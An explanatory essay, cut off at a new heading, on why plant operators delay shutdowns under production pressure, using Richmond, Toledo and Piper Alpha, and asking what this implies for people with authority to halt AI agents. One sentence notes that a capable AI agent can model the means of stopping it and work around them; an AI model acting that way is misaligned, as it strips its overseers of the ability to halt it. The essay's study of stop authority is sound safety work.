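# Operators' reluctance to shut down systems under production pressure, and what it suggests about stopping AI agents

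## What does it mean to trip a system, and who may order it?

A trip is a rapid shutdown of equipment, or of a whole process, to a safer state. A person may order it, or instruments may start it automatically. Refineries, chemical plants, offshore platforms and power stations all rely on trips because these sites hold materials or energy that can kill people if control fails. In nuclear power, the usual word is scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram as the sudden shutting down of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods.

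The people who run such plants usually have the authority to trip them. But investigators of several serious accidents have found that operators saw signs of trouble and kept the plant running. A needless trip is expensive, and managers or colleagues can blame whoever ordered it. The same problem may now arise at companies whose AI systems act on their own for long periods, since somebody has to decide when to halt them.

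### From alarm to trip

Suppose a vessel in a chemical plant normally runs at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure, and may burst above 16 bar. A valve downstream sticks, and the pressure starts to climb by 0.2 bar a minute. The ordinary control system can't compensate. At 12 bar an alarm sounds in the control room, and the operator can cut the feed, send someone to free the valve, or trip the unit by hand. If the pressure reaches 14 bar, the safety instrumented system trips the unit automatically. This system is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the normal controls, that shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit.

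The numbers are invented, but the order of events is standard. An engineering article in the *Revamps 2025 Issue* of PTQ, a refining magazine, gives the same order and divides the time before the process becomes unsafe into the time to trip and the time left for the automatic system to respond. In the example, the pressure takes 20 minutes to climb from 10 bar to the trip point, and the system then has 10 minutes to make the vessel safe. The operator has the 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip to act.

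In *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*, Foord describes the typical design assumption that a "pre-trip" alarm gives the operator a chance to maintain production, and that the trip follows if he or she fails. An operator who spends the minutes between the alarm and the trip trying to keep the plant producing is therefore doing the job as designed. The habit of avoiding trips starts in routine upsets where avoiding them is correct.

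The arrangement is sound only if the automatic part works. Foord gives the example of a power station where cold fluid could have made a pipe brittle within seconds, but the valve meant to isolate it took many minutes to close. At other sites, technicians had tested a trip and left it in the test position. Operators may also bypass a trip by disabling it or its alarm so that the system can keep running. If an operator waits for the automatic system in any of these cases, it will act too late or not at all.

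### Where the human decision sits

An automatic trip happens only when a sensor reading passes a limit that engineers set in advance. People have to decide what to do about anything else, such as a reading that has drifted but is still within the limit, an odd vibration, or a puddle under a pipe. *Willingness to act* (2016), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, gives the example of someone who sees fumes coming from a pump and may not know whether they are steam or smoke.

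Automatic protection appears to miss many offshore gas leaks. Hilditch and McNay's *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates on UK Offshore Platforms* examined 2,619 accidental releases recorded between 1992 and 2015, of which fixed detectors apparently missed 48.5%. The detectors missed 36% of the major releases, and leaving out the minor ones raises the detection rate only from 51.5% to 55.5%. The misses were therefore not limited to small leaks that the detectors were never meant to catch, which is how engineers in the industry often explain them. The figures don't cover how crews learned of the undetected leaks or how quickly they responded, but they make it hard to argue that instruments have taken over the decision to shut down.

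Even where automatic protection is thorough, operators order some trips themselves. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* counts 779 scrams at US reactors from January 2011 to November 2026, based on reports to the NRC. Operators ordered 315 of them, about 40%. This is good evidence that operators will trip a reactor by hand, but it doesn't show how often they should have done so and didn't, because the count includes only trips that happened.

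*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), accepts that a person answering an alarm can form part of a safety instrumented system. HSE's *Control systems* says the chance that an operator will fail to take the correct action when a safety function depends on it is typically assumed to be one in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. The one-in-ten figure covers every kind of failure, so it does not distinguish an operator who never heard the alarm from one who heard it, understood it and held off.

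### Ability, authority, duty and willingness

When a plant should have stopped but did not, the reason nobody pressed the button depends on which of four things was missing.

The ability to stop a system is technical. It requires a working means of stopping that someone can reach in time. At the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia in 2009, the gates that should have shut off the water needed electric power to close. The power failed, the gates stayed open and, by Foord's account, 75 people drowned. An operator there who had only the powered control could not have closed the gates, even with full authority to do so.

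Stop authority is the recognised right to order a halt to a running system without first asking anyone else. Many more people may recommend a halt than may order one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, treats the technical means of stopping a system and the authority to stop it as separate dimensions because the person who sees the hazard is often not the person entitled to act on it.

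A duty to stop leaves an operator less discretion than the authority to stop. US chemical safety rules, set out in *Operating procedures* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), require written procedures that state when emergency shutdown is required and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. An operator with authority alone may trip the unit at 13 bar, but must do so if the procedure lists 13 bar as a condition for shutdown. The operator can then point to the procedure afterwards.

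A person who has the means and the authority to trip a system must also be willing to do it. The Energy Institute quotes a joke from an offshore platform whose crew called the emergency shutdown button the "P45" button, after the form that British workers receive when they leave a job. The joke is weak evidence of how anyone behaves in an emergency, but it makes sense only if the crew has the button and the authority to press it.

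People can also fail to stop a machine when they have no production to protect. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use. A few tried to help in other ways. Perhaps they did not think of the button, or did not see it. Cases like this are a reason not to assume that every late stop in industry was a choice of output over safety.

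### Kinds of stop

An order to stop can mean several things, and accident reports do not always distinguish them. An emergency shutdown, the trip already described, is fast and hard to reverse for hours or days. A controlled shutdown brings the plant down in a set order over a longer time. Perez explains that a running process often keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. A controlled shutdown may therefore be the safer choice for an operator.

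A load reduction keeps the plant running at a lower rate. It gives operators more time and costs less than a shutdown, but they may have to handle a fault and an unusual operating state at once. The Energy Institute describes a shift manager who faced this choice twice, when equipment failed in one part of his plant. He could have kept producing by drawing on the storage between units. He shut the whole plant down instead, which spared his crew from repairing the failure while running the plant in an unfamiliar way. Cutting the load is still a response to the danger, even if it might not be enough, and it would be wrong to record it as doing nothing.

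A stop-work call halts a job but may leave the process running. Stop-work authority is a company policy or legal rule that lets any worker halt a job they think is unsafe. The US offshore rules in the eCFR give it to all personnel "without fear of reprisal" when there is imminent danger, and anyone who receives the call must comply at once. Work resumes only when one named person, the holder of "ultimate work authority", decides the danger has passed.

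On paper this looks like stop authority for everybody, but in practice it seems to cover much less. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) examined the policy at a Californian refinery. Workers had used it successfully when a colleague skipped a step in a procedure or wore the wrong protective equipment. During a pipe leak in August 2012, some of them recommended shutting down the crude oil unit, but they did not formally invoke the policy and left the decision to the managers present. One told investigators, "I let the head operator handle the decisions". Shutting down a refinery unit is very different from stopping a colleague on a ladder, even where the same sentence in a policy covers both.

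### Four outcomes and who pays for them

The person deciding whether to trip the plant does not know whether the danger is real. The danger may be real or not, and the person may trip the plant or keep it running, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Dangerous condition? | Plant tripped in time? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trip | Yes | Yes | The company loses output and pays for repair and restart; workers and neighbours escape harm |
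| False trip | No | Yes | The company loses output; the person who ordered the trip may take the blame |
| Missed trip | Yes | No, or too late | Workers, neighbours and the environment suffer any harm; the company may lose the plant |
| Correct continuation | No | No | Nobody; the company and its customers keep the output |

A false trip is a trip that occurs when there is no dangerous condition. Engineers call it a spurious trip when an instrument or automatic system caused it. A missed trip occurs when there is a dangerous condition and the system is tripped too late or not at all, even if nobody is hurt.

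False trips and missed trips harm different people at different times. A false trip interrupts production immediately, and if a person ordered it, everyone knows who. By NukeWorker's count, US reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to near full power after a scram over the past five years, although that average includes repairs to whatever had gone wrong. A missed trip may do no harm for years and then kill people who had no part in the decision. The trip threshold is the probability of danger above which stopping is the better choice, and it depends on the sizes of these losses.

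The outcomes are also hard to tell apart afterwards. A correct trip prevents the accident that would have shown it was needed, so it can look like a false trip unless an inspection finds the fault. A missed trip that causes no harm looks like good judgement. Operators and their managers learn from this record, which makes stopping seem less justified than it was.

### What counts as reluctance

Production pressure is any incentive, stated or implied, to keep a system running when safety might call for slowing or stopping it. Psychologists define it somewhat differently. *The impact of emotional contagion on workplace safety* follows the researchers Probst and Graso in tying it to goals that serve "organizational profits and/or efficiency". That would leave out a grid controller who keeps a line in service because a hospital depends on it, though that controller is under pressure too. An organisation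 with a serious safety programme may still put production pressure on its staff. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, a study of risky behaviour at work, warns against treating the two as opposites, since an organisation can push hard for both.

Reluctance, in the strict sense, is delay by someone who sees a possible danger and is able and authorised to stop. This excludes much that looks similar. Foord reprints a fictional control-room story from a 1997 report for HSE, based partly on real incidents, in which an operator named Reg struggles to keep his plant from tripping. Saving one section would be worth £20,000 an hour, and his boss is always complaining about "avoidable losses". Alarms arrive at more than thirty a minute, and Reg never sees the one for a high level in a tank, which is in the middle of eight pages of alarms. Gas escapes and ignites. Reg is under production pressure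 throughout, and that may well explain where he was looking, but he was not reluctant to act on the tank alarm, because he did not know about it.

Instructions can also cause delay. Foord reports that during the first Channel Tunnel fire, the defined response to an alarm began with checking that it was not false, which contributed to a significant delay before the train driver heard about the fire. A controller who follows such a procedure is doing what the organisation told him to do, so the fault lies with the procedure and a bolder controller is not the obvious remedy.

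The definition does not require a bad motive or a bad result. An operator who sees vapour and takes two minutes to find out whether it is steam has delayed, and may have been right to. Establishing a case of reluctance therefore requires evidence of what the operator saw, when they saw it, and what they were then free to do. Showing that the delay was a mistake and showing that production pressure caused it each require separate evidence.

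Do people with stop authority delay in this sense often enough to matter? And would people delay in the same way when stopping AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers and accounts? The counterpart of the plant operator would be a stop-holder, a person or body with authority to halt an AI agent, a group of agents or a deployed model. Perez analyses escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents in the same terms, but identifies one difference in kind, which is that a capable agent can model the means of stopping it and work around them, while a pressure vessel cannot. That difference affects whether a stop-holder is able to stop the agent, but even a stop-holder whose controls work perfectly still has to decide to use them.

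## What have refinery and chemical plant operators done when they could shut down?

On 6 August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, kept a leaking unit running for more than two and a half hours before anyone ordered a shutdown. The order came too late to prevent a large fire. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) reconstructs the afternoon, partly from interviews with people who were there. The report is by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone.

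### The leak at Richmond

The leak came from an 8-inch pipe carrying light gas oil, which is similar to diesel, away from a distillation column. The oil was about 640°F (338°C), roughly hot enough to catch fire in air without a spark.

At about 3:50 p.m. an operator on routine rounds found a puddle 18 inches across, fed by drips from an insulated pipe 14 feet overhead. The operator realized that nobody could isolate the pipe from the column, so stopping the flow would mean shutting down the whole crude oil unit. The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader came to look and saw about 40 drips a minute. They judged the leak serious, but not bad enough to require a shutdown. Soon after 4:00 they called the refinery's own fire department, which taped off a 20-foot square around the leak.

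From about 4:15, more people arrived to advise. Two inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe but that, based on measurements as recent as two months earlier, the wall would last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local fault, such as a support rubbing against the pipe. At about 5:00 the shift team leader went to the control room and told the board operator, who runs the unit from there, to cut the feed to the line by 5,000 barrels a day. About 10,800 barrels a day were still flowing through the pipe when it failed.

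The group also called in a contractor who fits clamps over leaks in pipes that are still in use. They wanted to see the hole before choosing between a clamp and a shutdown, so they began removing the insulation. Firefighters pulled at it from the ground with a hooked pole, but gave up when the pipe moved. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it to cut the insulation away. They carried on when white vapour began to come out. Then the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. The hose teams put the fire out, and the two firefighters climbed down.

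Operations staff next had the hose teams knock off the remaining insulation with jets of water. By the time the insulation was off, liquid was spraying from the pipe, and several operations managers decided to shut the unit down. A vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees and ignited at about 6:30, just after 18 of them had got out. The other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, escaped through the flames in his protective clothing. Six employees suffered minor injuries, and about 15,000 local people sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

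### Who wanted to shut down, and who decided

At least two workers argued for a shutdown. One told investigators he had said the unit should be shut down if nobody could isolate the pipe, then walked away and left the decision to the head operator. According to the Energy Institute, the people at the scene discussed an operator's suggestion to shut down and rejected it.

The second worker questioned the insulation job itself. He thought the leak might be higher up than the group believed, and that shutting the line down would be safer. Operations managers replied that this was an emergency and the job had to go ahead at once. Everybody else seemed to agree, so he stopped arguing. "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself," he told the Board.

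Neither of them formally invoked Chevron's stop-work policy. In the Board's view, a formal call could have shut down the whole unit, but nobody knows whether the managers would have obeyed one.

The shift team leader and the managers do meet the strict definition of reluctance. They saw a possible danger, since they had called out the fire department and had hoses aimed at the pipe. They had the means and authority to shut down but delayed.

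It is harder to say whether they were wrong to delay, at least for the first part of the afternoon, because people who think a sound pipe has a small hole in it have some reason to inspect it before they shut down a refinery unit. The reassuring measurements came from a neighbouring elbow, whose steel contained more silicon and so corroded much more slowly than the straight section that failed. An inspector had found in 2002 that the straight section had lost about a third of its wall, but that result was kept only as a note in the inspection database, and nobody measured the section again. Some firefighters believed the oil was at 130°F, and the Board thinks some of them would have objected to the job if they had known the true temperature.

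That reason had mostly gone once vapour appeared and the insulation caught fire. The group then knew the leak could ignite but kept trying to expose it. This was the clearest misjudgement of the afternoon, but ordering a shutdown then might not have prevented the accident. The Board says shutting down the unit takes hours, but it also concludes that there was enough time between finding the leak and the rupture for an emergency shutdown, or at least to empty the pipe of liquid. If both are right, the order had to come early, when waiting seemed most reasonable.

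The evidence that production pressure caused the delay is indirect. None of the workers the Board quotes on the subject mentions lost output. The Board instead points to a pattern that includes an earlier leak at Richmond, from a pipe carrying hot jet fuel in another unit in April 2010. Operators reported that leak and expressed serious concern about running the unit, but it stayed in operation for two more days, until the leak became much worse. The managers who received those warnings had two days to consider them, so they fit the definition of reluctance at least as well as the managers in 2012. The Board describes both episodes as "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people in an organisation come to accept events that are not supposed to happen.

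### Why stop-work authority worked on ladders and not on leaks

Workers at Richmond had used the policy successfully against ordinary job hazards. The Board found that they had difficulty using it in what it calls process safety situations, such as a leak, a vibration or a process upset, especially when a shutdown was under discussion.

Somebody who sees a colleague working at height without a harness can usually point to a rule, and the job can resume as soon as the colleague puts a harness on. Chevron had no leak procedure, so workers at Richmond had no rule for how bad a leak had to be before the unit was shut down. The people at the pipe had to argue the question from scratch, in front of their managers, during an emergency. A worker who wanted to stop had to contradict a group that included more senior people and had already settled on a plan. The Board also mentions the belief that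 somebody higher up should decide, which is close to what the first worker told its investigators.

The Board had already encountered this problem at the Tosco Avon refinery, also in California, where a fire killed four people in 1999 while workers were replacing a pipe. Managers there said the workers had the authority to stop the unsafe job and should have used it. The Board replied that people can use such authority only once work is under way, when the pressure to finish is greatest and idle contractors are costing money. A worker may also have to defy a supervisor's direct instructions.

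The Board lists "reluctance among employees to use their Stop Work Authority" among the causes that contributed to the Richmond fire, and it repeated the finding in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017). It separately lists the decisions that encouraged people to keep a unit running despite hazardous leaks. These findings concern different people. The managers could decide to shut down and put it off, while the workers who deferred to them may not have thought the decision was theirs. The policy allowed employees to stop "work", and probably nobody at Richmond read this as permission for one operator to shut down a crude unit over the head operator's objection. If it did not give that permission, those workers had no authority to stop the unit and fall outside the strict definition, even though the Board calls their behaviour "reluctance". California's later refinery rule deals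 separately with the right to stop work and the right to shut down a unit.

### What the surveys measured

In 2008 and 2010, before the fire, Chevron had an outside company survey its Richmond staff about stopping unsafe work. The Board uses their answers to criticize the refinery's safety culture. Chevron disputes that criticism, citing a different survey, in the Richmond Standard's *Survey finds Richmond Refinery safety culture strong*.

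| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 389 operators and mechanics | They stop unsafe work by anyone, at any time | 68% (95% wanted this to be so) |
| 2008 and 2010 | 47, then 139 managers and engineers | They stop unsafe work by anyone, at any time | 77%, then 64% |
| 2008 and 2010 | 389, then 365 operators and mechanics | Stopping unsafe work "could get you in trouble" | 7%, then 12% |
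| 2008 and 2010 | 389, then 365 operators and mechanics | People stop unsafe work and know they will have backing | 42%, then 39% |
| Survey cited by Chevron | Refinery workers | They feel free to use stop-work authority in any work activity | 93% |

The 2008 survey shows a gap of 27 percentage points between what operators and mechanics said they did and what they wanted to do. The surveyors thought this might reflect "a perceived barrier". The gap is reasonable evidence that something held a large minority back, although people were describing their own behaviour and may have made it sound better than it was.

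The change between the two surveys is weaker evidence than the Board suggests. The Board concludes that employees had become less willing to use their authority, but on that question it gives 2010 figures only for managers and engineers. It calls their fall from 77% to 64% statistically significant, but only 47 of them answered in 2008, and an ordinary comparison of two samples shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine. The rise in the share of operators and mechanics who expected trouble is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a difference of that size only about one time in sixty. Still, only one in eight of them chose that answer in 2010.

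Chevron accepted a number of the Board's findings and said it had completed 79 of the 86 actions that followed from its own investigation. It rejected the Board's account of the refinery's "current" safety culture. The 93% figure comes from a survey by a third party that Contra Costa County commissioned, and Chevron adds that the refinery's overall results beat the surveyor's benchmark for North American refineries. Chevron's statement doesn't give the survey's date or the number of respondents. In April 2013 Contra Costa Health Services (2013) told the refinery that it would carry out a full safety audit, including a review of safety culture, and the survey may have been part of that. If so, the workers answered after the fire had made stop-work authority a public issue, and their answers can't show what they would have said in 2012. The Board's account of the years before the fire and Chevron's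 account of the years after it could both be right.

The earlier survey also asked what people do, while the later one asked whether they feel free to do it. A worker could truthfully say he feels free to stop any job and still leave the decision to shut down a crude unit to the head operator. None of the questions was about shutting down a process, which is the decision that went wrong.

The same limit applies to a figure the Board cites from outside Chevron. The RAD Group surveyed 2,600 workers in 2010, mostly in oil and gas services, and found that they directly intervened in 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. Those who held back mainly feared that the other person would become angry or defensive, or doubted that they could stop the act. These are reasons for not confronting a colleague, and they provide little evidence about how an operator decides whether to shut down a unit.

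### A refinery that did not shut down, but perhaps did not hesitate

The Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) covers a fire in Oregon, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 that killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey. They were draining a drum that normally held only gas but had filled with naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid. The Board lists the refinery's failure to shut down, or to put the plant into a standby mode called hot circulation, "through the use of Stop Work Authority or otherwise", as one of the contributing causes.

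The finding is explicit, but it doesn't establish that anyone saw the danger and delayed a shutdown. An early-morning leak had already forced other units to shut down. Over the next twelve hours the control room recorded 3,712 alarms, about five a minute. The Board considers more than ten alarms in ten minutes too many for a person to respond to effectively. That evening a board operator opened a valve that sent naphtha into a tower set up for vapour only. The tower overflowed into the drum, whose high-level alarm sounded at about 6:10 p.m.

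The board operator noticed the alarm and radioed the outside operators to check. One of them told investigators that the sight glass, a window that shows the liquid level, was clear, with no liquid line. He could not tell whether the drum was full or empty, so he opened a drain to find out. Draining vessels was a common task at the refinery. The vapour cloud ignited at 6:46.

Naphtha had overflowed into the same drum in November 2019, but that time operators looking for the cause closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. Staff at Toledo could therefore act once they understood what was happening, and the Board thinks that less overloaded operators might have done so in 2022. On this evidence, Toledo looks mainly like a failure to recognise the danger, as at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. A supervisor who knew how unstable the plant had become and kept it running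 anyway would be a better example of reluctance, but the finding includes no such person.

It's also unclear how much authority the operators had. The Board recommended a policy that "clearly provides employees with the authority to stop work", especially during alarm floods and other abnormal situations. The refinery's new owner has since introduced a procedure and training, and the Board closed the recommendation in May 2025, according to *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025).

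### An operator with every right to trip

H2Tools' *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated* recounts a case history from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, without naming the plant or the date. Written procedures allowed the operators on duty to start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. The training material repeated this, and operators confirmed in interviews that they had received the training and understood it.

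A runaway reaction then produced heat faster than the plant could remove it, and temperature and pressure rose rapidly. The operator in the control room did not shut the process down. Flammable material escaped and exploded, injuring people and badly damaging the plant. The operator told investigators he hadn't felt comfortable making the decision and that a supervisor should have been there to make it. When they asked why, he said investigators had often second-guessed people who used their authority to shut down.

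The records supported him. Reports on earlier shutdowns described other steps that would have brought the process under control and kept it running. Some suggested disciplining the operators, although the company never did.

Suppose an operator trips a reactor at the first sign of a runaway. The next day an investigator studies the charts and design data and finds that more cooling would have calmed the reaction without a shutdown. That finding may well be correct and worth teaching, but the operator had perhaps two minutes and could not know whether the cooling would work. A report that compares the trip with the best option anyone can find afterwards will make nearly every trip look avoidable. Operators who read enough of these reports will conclude that their authority to shut down is safe to use only when nothing else could have worked, which they can seldom know at the time.

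This case fits the strict definition most closely among the refinery and chemical plant cases. The operator had the authority to shut down and said he was uncomfortable using it, so he does not seem to have missed what was happening. Production pressure was also present in an unusual form, since the investigators themselves had treated continued running as the better result. The main weakness is that the case relies on one man's account, given after an explosion, when he had good reason to want others to share the blame. The reports that H2Tools describes give his explanation some independent support.

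### A correct trip that the manager punished

AIChE's *Don't Do This!* (2017), an article in the magazine *Chemical Engineering Progress*, collects some of the worst safety practices its authors have seen. In one story, a plant's lead operator radioed the board operator to trip a furnace, and the board operator did so immediately. Before the trip sequence had finished, the plant manager came running round the corner, shouting not to trip it.

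The lead operator was right. During the previous maintenance shutdown, workers had blasted carbon deposits out of the furnace piping with beads, and the blasting had worn the metal thin. A 16-inch bend at the furnace outlet was so thin that it was turning translucent. It held hot, flammable gas at 250 pounds per square inch, about 17 times atmospheric pressure, and the authors believe that a failure would have caused a massive explosion.

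After the furnace had cooled, the manager assembled the operating staff and demanded that nobody interrupt the process again without his personal approval. Some operators refused on safety grounds and were told they could lose their jobs.

Neither operator showed any reluctance. The manager's response shows that operators can be blamed for a trip even when the danger is real, as the thin pipe showed it was here. His order would also have changed how an investigator classified the next delay. An operator who waited for his approval would no longer have stop authority, and so would not count as reluctant in the strict sense. Any reluctance would be the manager's, although the plant would keep running just the same.

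The same article describes refinery operators who had bypassed a safeguard long before any emergency. An automatic steam purge would have quenched the furnace burners when they tripped, so that they could not ignite a cloud of gas. The operators had closed its steam valves by hand, ostensibly to prevent false activations and keep the furnaces running more of the time. Even after learning what the purge was for, they refused to recommend restoring it. No manager was shouting at them and they had plenty of time to think, so fear of blame in the moment can't explain the choice. They also weren't delaying a response to an immediate danger, so this isn't a case of reluctance either. The article includes both stories because they were bad cases, so they don't show how common such conduct is.

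### The manager who shut down twice

People in this industry do not always wait to shut down. The Energy Institute's note describes a shift manager who twice shut down his whole plant when equipment failed in one part of it, a case from a 2013 book on operational decisions by the researcher Jan Hayes. The manager could have kept producing from storage, a compromise like the Richmond group's decision to cut the feed and work on the pipe while oil was still flowing through it. He rejected that option because it would have left his crew with two problems to manage instead of one.

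His position was also simpler than that of the workers at Richmond, because the decision was his and he did not have to persuade a more senior person standing beside the leak. According to the Energy Institute, managers who make decisions of this kind see using judgement as their job and do not simply follow rules. He plainly does not meet the definition of reluctance. The note does not establish that either failure would have led to an accident if he had kept the plant running, so it does not settle whether he was right to shut it down.

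## Did offshore crews delay shutdown at Piper Alpha and on the Deepwater Horizon?

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by the American company Occidental. Explosions and fire destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept producing while it burned. Their crews have become a standard example of people who knew about a disaster and didn't shut down.

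### How the platforms were connected

Occidental also ran Claymore, while Texaco ran Tartan. According to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), Tartan sent its oil to Claymore, and the combined oil joined Piper's at a Y-shaped junction and flowed on to a terminal at Flotta in Orkney. Oil from Claymore and Tartan could reach the fire only by flowing backwards from the junction along Piper's line. Piper had an emergency shutdown valve on that line to prevent this, but the valve appears not to have closed tightly.

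Gas travelled separately, through three pipelines attached to Piper. Sylvester-Evans, an engineer whose firm investigated the disaster for the public inquiry, lists them in his paper *Background*. The line from Tartan was 11.5 miles long and held about 450 tonnes of gas, and the Claymore line held 260 tonnes. The largest held 1,280 tonnes and ran to MCP-01, a compression platform on the route to the Scottish coast.

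Someone on Claymore who assumed that Piper's valve had shut would have thought his oil was going to Orkney. The popular description of two neighbours pumping oil and gas into a burning platform leaves out the valve and the pipeline junction, both of which affect what the managers could have known.

### What Piper's own crew did

At about 21:45, a pump on Piper Alpha tripped. The pump returned condensate, the liquid that forms when gas is compressed and cooled, to the oil line. As Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains, liquid was rising in the process vessels and could have forced the whole platform to shut down. The crew set about starting a second pump, which was out of service for maintenance. They didn't know that other workers had removed its safety valve and covered the opening with a plate that nobody had tested for leaks. Condensate most likely escaped there and exploded at about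 22:00.

The Piper Alpha crew had a strong reason to keep the platform running, but they weren't, strictly speaking, reluctant to shut it down, because they didn't know about the missing valve. According to Sylvester-Evans, the first gas alarm came only one or two minutes before the explosion, and an operator went to investigate it. Most of the other gas alarms came in the last seconds. The blast knocked down the men in the control room, and the operator there pressed the emergency shutdown button before he escaped.

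Managers above the offshore crew had already put production first. Occidental had planned to shut Piper down during major construction work that summer, then decided to keep it producing. In a workshop account published by the National Academies, Steve Rae, who survived the disaster, says Occidental had pushed the platform's systems to their maximum capacity from the start. This is evidence of production pressure, but the managers thought their plans for the work were adequate, so they were not delaying a response to a danger they had seen.

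### Forty-five minutes on Claymore

The charge of reluctance to shut down is more serious against the managers of the other two platforms. The times below combine the chronology in Macleod and Richardson with one from Rae's slides (2016, in *Piper Alpha*). Rae was on Piper that night, so his times for the other platforms are second-hand.

| Time | Piper | Claymore and Tartan |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion, followed by an oil fire | Both lose contact with Piper |
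| 22:15 | Some of the crew have climbed down to sea level | Claymore's manager gets confirmation of the fire and tells staff to keep pumping; Tartan's manager orders gas export to stop |
| 22:20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts | |
| 22:40 | | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
| 22:50 | The gas line to MCP-01 bursts | |
| 23:00 | | Claymore starts to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | The gas line to Claymore bursts | |

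Claymore's manager waited about 45 minutes before shutting down after getting confirmation from the Tharos, a firefighting and support vessel beside Piper. Tartan's manager acted on gas at once but took about 25 minutes to start shutting down oil. According to other accounts, Tartan's gas line closed at about 22:30, which may be when his order took effect.

The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha* gives the usual explanation, that the crews "did not believe they had the authority" to shut off production. A teaching handout, Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, blames company pressure to maintain production. These explanations differ because a manager with no authority to stop production would have had to wait even if nobody cared about output.

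The managers were legally in charge. Since 1971 Britain had required every offshore installation to have a registered manager responsible for the safety of the people on board. Parliament made the rule after a drilling rig, the Sea Gem, collapsed in 1965 and an inquiry called for an "unquestioned authority" on such rigs. If Rae is right, Tartan's manager also used his authority that night, ordering gas export to stop within minutes of the news. It's hard to see why he would have been entitled to stop the gas but not the oil.

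Still, both managers chose to wait for orders from Aberdeen before shutting down production. They worked for different companies, so a rule specific to Occidental can't explain why both waited. Human Factors 101 says the crews "did not feel empowered" to shut down without instruction from shore. That may well describe how they felt, but it is a weaker claim than that they lacked the authority.

The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, emphasised preparation. Human Factors 101 quotes its finding that the two managers were "ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform". They had never trained together for the loss of one platform, and every procedure for dealing with the other platforms depended on working communications. The inquiry thought joint training would have prevented much of the misunderstanding, delay and indecision. Its finding of indecision implies that the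 managers had the authority to decide.

Lost communications explain part of the delay, as Macleod and Richardson say. A manager who heard nothing from Piper at 22:05 could reasonably have tried to find out more. By 22:15 the Tharos had confirmed the explosion and fire, so lost communications were a much weaker explanation for Claymore's delay from then on.

In an interview in Newswise's *Oil Platform Managers Competence Is Key to Containing Damage During Crises*, Rhona Flin, a psychologist who has studied offshore managers since the 1980s, describes managers' "reluctance" to shut down Piper and the two connected platforms. She says they were reluctant because they "did not fully assess the developing crisis". She adds that Piper had a strong production culture and that a platform can take days to return to full output. By her account, companies hired these managers to run platforms and meet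 production schedules, and the managers saw handling a crisis as a minor part of the job.

Flin's explanation combines reluctance with a failure to recognise the danger. Claymore's manager knew about the fire and could stop his own production. He was waiting for an order to shut down, so he had presumably seen some reason to consider it. It is uncertain whether he realised that his oil could flow back to Piper. If he did, he delayed out of reluctance. If he thought the valve had closed, he misjudged the danger, although the gas line that burst at 22:20 gave him good reason to reconsider.

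Claymore's manager was probably somewhat reluctant to shut down, at least after 22:20. The case against Tartan's manager is weaker, because he stopped the more obviously dangerous supply first and began stopping the oil 20 minutes before Claymore did. There is no direct evidence that either man was thinking about lost output.

### Would an earlier shutdown have saved Piper?

Stopping the gas sooner would have made almost no difference. Macleod and Richardson conclude that the other platforms could not have emptied the gas lines in time, because they could burn off only a little gas in the minutes available.

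Rae's figures support this. Claymore and Tartan together supplied about 43 million cubic feet of gas on the day of the disaster, and the Tartan line held 18 million when it burst. Even if all the flow had come from Tartan, it would have added only 0.6 million cubic feet in the 20 minutes between the explosion and the rupture, about 3% of what was already in the pipe. Nearly two-thirds of the gas in the three lines was in the one to MCP-01, which neither manager controlled.

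Macleod and Richardson believe that shutting the oil lines between platforms earlier, by contrast, would probably have helped. Oil from Claymore and Tartan came out of the broken pipe on Piper, ran across the floor and spilled to the level below. There it fed a pool of fire directly under the gas lines, and the heat burst them.

By Rae's chronology, however, Claymore's manager had confirmation only at 22:15, five minutes before the first rupture, when the Tartan line burst. A shutdown at 22:15 might not have reduced the backflow fast enough, because the main oil line held around 70,000 tonnes. Macleod and Richardson consider Piper doomed once the Tartan line burst at 22:20, and most of the manager's 45-minute delay came after that.

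The later delay may still have done harm. By 22:50 rescuers had picked up about 39 of the 61 survivors, so people were still escaping long after the first gas line burst. Smoke caused 109 of the deaths, and burning oil produces a lot of smoke. With less oil burning, some of those who died might have had longer to get out, though nobody can say how many.

### Two ways to stop on the Deepwater Horizon

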